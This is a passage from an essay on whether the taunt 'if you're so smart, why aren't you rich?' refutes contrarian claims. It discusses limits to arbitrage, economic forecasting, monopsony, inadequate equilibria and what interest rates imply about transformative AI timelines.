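A defender of the EMH can reply that a market doesn't need large funds with nervous clients, because a million people could each put a little of their own money into a cheap asset and restore its price without anyone risking much. Shleifer and Vishny answer that those people usually don't know enough to recognise the error. They accept that enough independent traders with spare cash would undo the effect, but they expect most experts in a market to have invested already by the time a price is badly wrong.

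This answer works best for obscure errors, but it is well known that shares with low prices relative to their companies' assets have tended to do better than fashionable ones. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that this pattern has lasted because profiting from it takes time. An investor who bought a broad set of these cheap shares had only about a 60% chance of beating the S&P 500 in a given year, though the odds were much better over five years, and a new manager may not keep his clients through two bad years. Fama and his colleague Kenneth French explain the same pattern as compensation for extra risk, so the joint hypothesis problem applies to it too.

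Alon Brav, J. B. Heaton and Si Li tested whether anomalies are stronger among shares whose prices jump around unpredictably, as they should be if risk keeps arbitrageurs away. They found this for shares that seemed too expensive but not for those that seemed too cheap. That fits the Palm case well but fits poorly with Shleifer and Vishny's model, which is about an asset that is too cheap. The arbitrageurs in that model also make money on average, though they lose it at the worst moments. The model explains why a particular person who was right might have gone broke, but not why people who are repeatedly right and have patient backers would stay poor.

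Those backers are hard to find, partly because an investor who has heard enough to be convinced by an idea can often use it without paying the person who had it. LTCM tried to hide its trades by using different banks for the two halves of each one, but rivals worked out many of them. In January 1998 a new fund with a similar strategy raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away.

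Some traders benefit from being copied. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes investors with little money who spend heavily on research into overvalued companies and then publish what they find. If other shareholders believe the research and sell, the price falls and the investors profit, without needing enough capital to move the price themselves. This depends on evidence that strangers can check, which is easier to provide for a company's false accounts than for a forecast.

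## What the taunt proves against people who claim to know better

People mostly put the taunt to forecasters, professors and others who say that the majority has got something wrong. As an argument, it needs four premises:

1. What the person claims to know implies a profitable trade.
2. The person could make the trade.
3. They would want to.
4. If they made it, we would see the result.

When all four premises are true, a person's lack of money is good evidence against their claim, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. The newspaper reader who knew that Palm was overpriced couldn't make the trade, and Thales, if the usual moral of his story is right, didn't want to be rich.

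### Economists who forecast

McCloskey aims her American Question at economists who predict interest rates or tell governments how to steer the economy. All four premises look plausible in their case. Anyone who knows where interest rates are going can profit by trading bonds, and a professor with some savings can do that through a broker. In a passage that Cafe Hayek quotes, McCloskey writes that economists who knew enough to fine-tune the economy would be "fabulously wealthy".

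Some economists have tried to get rich from their forecasts. Coy reports in *If Economists Are So Smart, Why Ain't They Rich?* that McCloskey's senior colleagues at the University of Chicago speculated in bonds in the 1970s, and that Milton Friedman told her interest rates, then at 6%, were bound to fall. They rose to 10%, and "the wise economists lost their shirts". A good forecaster can lose one bet, so this is weak evidence about what Friedman knew. But it weakens one of Coy's explanations, that economists aren't trying to get rich. Many surely aren't (the median American economist earned $105,630 in 2021, less than the median theatrical make-up artist), but if economists could predict interest rates, even a few who wanted to get rich would make enough money for everyone to notice.

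FEE's *Book Review* (1991) summarises McCloskey's explanation of why clients pay for economic forecasts even if the forecasts don't work. Early in the twentieth century, American courts began to hold trustees liable for bad investments if they had not taken advice. Trustees therefore needed advice whether or not it was any good, and McCloskey remarks that the courts might as well have told them to consult Ouija boards.

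Gordon (1991), reviewing *If You're So Smart*, objects that McCloskey sometimes treats two questions as one: whether anyone can predict the economy, and whether anyone who could would tell the public. Successful forecasters may exist and keep their methods to themselves, so Gordon is right that a shortage of famous, rich forecasters doesn't prove that forecasting is impossible. But his objection is little help to an economist who has just published a forecast, because that economist is giving away what a silent forecaster would trade on. The taunt works well against him unless he traded first.

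McCloskey thinks economists do know things, and she compares them to theatre critics, who can teach people about *Hamlet* without being able to write it. "Smartness of the expert's sort cannot proceed to riches," she writes in a passage reprinted as Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar point in *If economists are so smart, why aren't they rich?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He lists three main ways to beat the market: selling a new product, hiring brilliant mathematicians, and noticing a change before other investors do. He thinks training in economics helps little with any of them. An economist can know why a past inflation happened without being able to predict next year's interest rate.

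### Professors who say workers are underpaid

The economist Don Boudreaux puts the question to colleagues who believe that employers of low-paid workers have monopsony power, meaning that these employers face so little competition for staff that they can pay workers less than their work is worth. In Cafe Hayek's *The American Question*, Boudreaux argues that any professor who believes this could open a restaurant or a motel, lure the underpaid workers away with slightly better wages, and make a fortune. In 2013 he called the professors' failure to do so "powerful empirical evidence" that monopsony power does not exist.

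Boudreaux's argument is stronger than the ordinary taunt because it applies to everyone who holds the view, and only one of them has to want the money, as in the joke about the $20 bill. Boudreaux also allows that they could sell the idea to an experienced businessman instead of using it themselves.

David Henderson, who usually agrees with Boudreaux, replied on Econlib (2013). He accepts that a professor who calls a share too cheap should own some of it, since buying a share takes one simple transaction. But he argues that running a restaurant takes many other skills, and the owner has to get most of them right. Henderson learned this in the early 1980s, when he worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. Japan had agreed to limit the number of cars it shipped to the United States, and each car that got in seemed to fetch an extra $1,500 to $2,000. Henderson planned to buy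 cars bound for Guam and divert them to the mainland, and he suggested to a wealthy White House lawyer that they both quit their jobs to do it. The lawyer pointed out that Henderson knew about one apparent loophole and nothing about financing, shipping or selling cars, and Henderson kept his job.

One reader told him that he should have found a partner in the car trade, which is reasonable. The economist Daniel Kuehn raised a more serious problem. Many economists now think that employers have power over pay because changing jobs is hard and replacing staff is expensive. A new restaurant would face the same frictions, so it might not close the gap between what workers produce and what they earn, and its owner might make no unusual profit. Boudreaux replied that every market has such frictions and that entrepreneurs make money by finding ways around them. Some do, but his argument works only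 if the frictions are small enough to leave a worthwhile profit, and the professors' decision not to start businesses doesn't show that they are.

Henderson also has other reasons to doubt that monopsony is common. In Econlib's *Eric Posner on Monopsony*, he argues that economic theory predicts low wages when there is only one employer but makes no prediction when there are a few, which may compete fiercely for staff. This argument is a better reply to Posner, a law professor, than the suggestion that he open a motel.

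### Bills that nobody is paid to pick up

Alexander tested the free-money heuristic by asking whether a bill could lie in Times Square for a week. The example works because a huge crowd passes and anyone who picks up the bill can keep it. Outside markets, people who find an improvement often can't keep the gains. One of his readers at Slate Star Codex rewrote the joke so that the first economist recommends checklists and roundabouts, and the second replies that if anything so simple worked, everyone would already be doing it. But an engineer who persuades her town to build a roundabout gets no share of the money saved on accidents, so the town might leave a dangerous crossroads alone for decades, even if every driver can see the problem.

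Mancur Olson, an economist best known for his work on why groups fail to act in their common interest, thought that whole countries behave like this. In a 1996 paper called "Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk", he concluded that most of the difference in income between rich and poor countries comes from institutions and policies. If every country already made the most of what it has, poor countries would have to be short of something such as land, capital, technical knowledge or able workers. Olson argued that these shortages explain too little. For example, people who move from a poor country to a rich one soon earn far more with the same skills. A citizen who would gain from better institutions, such as honest courts, can't buy them, and if she campaigns for them, she spends her own time and money on something that benefits everybody.

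Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, makes the general argument in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He distinguishes efficient prices from merely inexploitable ones, which can be wrong without giving anyone a way to profit from the error. House prices in a booming town can be foreseeably too high, because nobody can borrow a house and sell it short. He extends the argument to institutions without prices. Suppose scientists want citations and their funders want prestige. A cheap treatment that would bring neither may go untested for years, however clever everyone is. A scientist willing to sacrifice her career to test it still has to find a funder willing to give up prestige. Someone who notices the treatment may be right about it and have no way to profit, and a bad policy can last because nobody is rewarded for fixing it.

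People who are wrong can use this excuse too, since almost any crank can explain why the experts have no incentive to listen to him. A 2024 post on Econlib takes a middle position, imagining a pavement covered in mud and leaves. Some real $20 bills are there, so nobody should dismiss a sighting out of hand, but most people who think they have spotted one are looking at a leaf and should check. Profit and loss test such beliefs in markets, and most new businesses fail. A mistaken theory about schools or medicine faces no such test, so it can last as long as the bad policy it was meant to replace.

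One reader of the post had confidently told his boss that the software they needed did not exist. The boss replied that he himself wasn't very smart, so if he could imagine something, someone must have already made it. The boss was right, and they bought the software. Another reader described an auction where a bidder who values an item at $2,000 is winning at $200. Either the other bidders have missed something or she has, and he thought there was no general rule for deciding which.

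Other people's failure to act on a claim is stronger evidence against it when they could profit by acting. Suppose a bidder at an auction thinks an item is worth $2,000, but none of her rivals will bid even $300. Their silence should worry her, because any of them could profit if she were right. A town's failure to build a roundabout is much weaker evidence that the roundabout is a bad idea, because the people who decide wouldn't profit in the same way.

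### Forecasts of transformative AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to people who expected transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, and relied on a standard rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected economic growth, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people care about the future than the present, partly because they may not live to see it. People have little reason to save for a future in which they expect to be much richer or dead. When they save less, less money is available to borrow, so interest rates rise. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, the real rate rises from 3% to 31% when expected growth rises from 2% to 30% a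 year.

At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising later to 4%. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI was impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. Because real rates in their data had never passed 5%, they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest forecasts.

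They allowed that the markets might be wrong, in which case investors were leaving a very large profit unclaimed, like the $20 bill in the joke. If real rates rose by three percentage points, the price of a typical US government bond would fall by about 12%, and they estimated the value at stake in long-term bonds at $1 trillion. They therefore argued that believers should consider betting against those bonds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already written that he was, or had been, doing so.

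Cowen asks people who predict doom whether they are short the market. He grants that nobody can collect after the apocalypse, but argues in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that they could profit from signs of trouble beforehand.

Critics of the interest-rate argument had already questioned whether a believer could profit at all. According to *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a bet on early AI ties up an investor's money until he is either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. A sensible believer would spend more now, and one person's spending doesn't move interest rates. He could make money sooner if other investors came to agree with him early enough for him to use it. A correct bet usually pays when the predicted event happens, but an investor who bet on extinction would be dead by then.

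Cowen replies that people who expect no fall in markets before the catastrophe are predicting that nothing in the next twenty years will persuade anyone else. He takes this as a sign that their argument is weak. His reply works well against someone who expects years of visible disasters, but less well against someone who expects a sudden catastrophe, because a danger can exist even if investors would be slow to notice it.

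Timing is also a problem. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if share prices fall a long way. Options expire, so someone whose predicted catastrophe is 15 years away would spend $75,000 to $150,000 on them before it happened. Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing instead. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within a year can borrow $10 without interest and expect to repay $5 on average. But few lenders offer long, unsecured loans to people who plan to spend the money and doubt they will be alive to repay it.

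The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes in the same post, has a simpler objection. He thinks that AI will probably boost the economy enormously and might kill everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. If worried people believe this, it gives them no reason to make the trade that Cowen wants them to make. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and he made money by doing so.

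### What happened to interest rates

Interest rates have since risen, as Chow and colleagues told people who expect transformative AI soon to bet they would, but by much less than their model predicts if such AI is near. The ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.95% by early December 2026, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). If longer real rates rose by the same 1.35 percentage points, the long-term bond fund that Chow and colleagues suggested selling short would have lost about 27% of its value. A short seller would have made a decent profit, equal to that loss minus the income owed to the fund's lender. But under their model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should have raised real rates by 6.5 percentage points.

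It is also unclear how much of the rise was due to AI. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not showing up in interest rates. Yields then climbed, and Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real rates. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and most of the rest to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). AI companies were also selling a lot of bonds, as Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, and heavy borrowing can raise interest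 rates even if nobody expects 30% growth.

Bond yields responded differently to two AI scares. When AI shares fell in early November, long-term yields barely moved, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that deficits were behind the rise in yields. Three weeks earlier, Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, had described a scare in which yields fell sharply despite two bad inflation reports that would normally have pushed them up.

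Economists have also challenged the rule that connects AI to interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so they pay a high price for safe assets. In an earlier model, from Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rose as households competed for wealth before the AI arrived.

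The evidence from AI releases is mixed too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that found yields fell around the release of mostly proprietary models. When Björkegren added models that anyone can download and modify, he found long-term yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release. This is the joint hypothesis problem again, since low real rates in 2022 may mean either that investors did not expect transformative AI or that the rule for inferring their expectations from rates was wrong.

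Forecasters have a clearer record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) estimated how fast AI would improve. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Both thought an AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI models did so in July of that year. People who expected fast progress were right to disagree with the consensus, at least about test scores. But high test scores are different from 30% growth or extinction, which the bond market was supposed to be forecasting.

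### Why one fortune proves little

Someone who bought Nvidia early because of a theory about AI now has a good answer to the taunt, but a fortune can come from luck. Alexander suggested that a billionaire who sees $20 bills everywhere may be right, at least for people with his skills. A reader replied that the billionaire might be the one lucky survivor among thousands who tried the same thing.

Suppose that one investor in ten is skilled and wins 60% of her yearly bets, while the others win half of theirs. A single win raises the chance that an investor is skilled from 10% to about 12%. Five wins in a row raise it to only about 22%. If 1,000 people with no skill each make five bets, about 31 will win every time, and we are likely to hear their theories rather than the others'.

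However many people buy one company's shares, their purchases are closer to a single bet than to five. Cowen adds that investors who buy shares can be completely wrong about the world and still earn a normal return. Nvidia's success is some evidence that AI would be valuable, which both worried and optimistic investors believed. It is almost no evidence about which group is right about the danger, since both earned the same return on the shares.
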